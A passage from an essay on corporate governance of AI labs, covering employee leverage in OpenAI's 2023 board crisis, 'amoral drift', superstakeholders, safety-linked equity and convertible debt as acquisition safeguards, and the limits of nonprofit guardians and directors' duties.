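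Staff who threaten to leave also need somewhere else to work. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, by Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, uses an economic model to show that a company might buy a start-up to shut down its closest competitor for specialised staff. The specialists then have fewer employers to choose from, which gives the buyer more power over them. A few researchers can still start their own lab if an investor will pay for the computers.

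Staff may also use their leverage for goals other than safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fried and Reiter. The threat defeated a board that was trying, at least in part, to protect a safety mission. The DeepMind staff who are seeking a union want stricter limits on their employer, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues would give up their jobs to get those limits.

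### Whether company structures resist profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers an explanation for what OpenAI's employees did. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies tend to shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to make it more profitable by making it dirtier. Even shareholders who dislike the plan accept the money, because each has so few votes that selling feels harmless. Managers who fear such a bid adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep their jobs.

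The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against shareholders but overlooked a more dangerous group, which it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own a share of the future profits and also control something the company can't do without. OpenAI's employees had scarce skills, and Microsoft had the computers. Both stood to lose a fortune if the company collapsed. In February 2024, three months after Altman's return, a sale of employees' shares valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

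On this theory, a parent company is the most powerful superstakeholder, because it owns all the shares and usually supplies the computers. A lab that couldn't resist Microsoft when it was only an investor would be very unlikely to resist it after being acquired.

The story is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the employees may have had other motives. Some were probably loyal to Altman, and others may have thought the board had explained itself badly. The chapter's explanation is openly speculative. Companies also don't always put profit first. In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable commercial cost.

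The chapter discusses several remedies. A lab could pay employees partly in shares that depend on meeting safety targets, or borrow through cheap debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some harms would appear only years after employees had received their shares, and that few investors want to lend on such terms. The debt is still an interesting model for an acquisition. Sellers could take part of the price as a note that converts into, say, 15% of the lab if the buyer breaks its promise. The note's value would grow with the lab, like the penalty in the worked example, and after conversion the buyer would no longer be the only shareholder.

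Fried and Reiter's objection to powerful guardians also applies to OpenAI's present structure. Under the company's charter, directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of its controlling nonprofit can block the company's actions on those questions. Although these powers are strong on paper, Fried and Reiter expect the guardians to use them cautiously for now, because competitors have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They add that guardians at one or two companies would do the public little good if companies without guardians took up the work they blocked.

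The paper that Fortune (2026) covered generalises from only three companies, which Fortune counts as one failure, one meltdown and one company that was just filing to go public. The paper's claim that OpenAI's board made the company less safe is also hard to test, because nobody knows what the old board would have done next. But the paper's point about competitors applies to acquisitions too, since even a perfectly enforceable ban on military use would bind only one buyer and not its competitors.

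Outsiders have had little success making OpenAI keep to its original purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce a nonprofit's mission, though Fried and Reiter suspect these officials may lack the will or the means. Musk, who had funded OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit, sued it for betraying its nonprofit mission and lost in May 2026.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation at a conference in Hamburg, takes a more optimistic view and argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. Directors have a duty to watch for serious risks to their company, including AI systems that hurt people, so the board of a large parent has a reason to care about safety at a lab it owns. But directors owe that duty to the company, and shareholders enforce it. The duty is therefore most useful against accidents that would be expensive for the parent,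 and much less useful against a profitable contract that the lab's founders had wanted to forbid.
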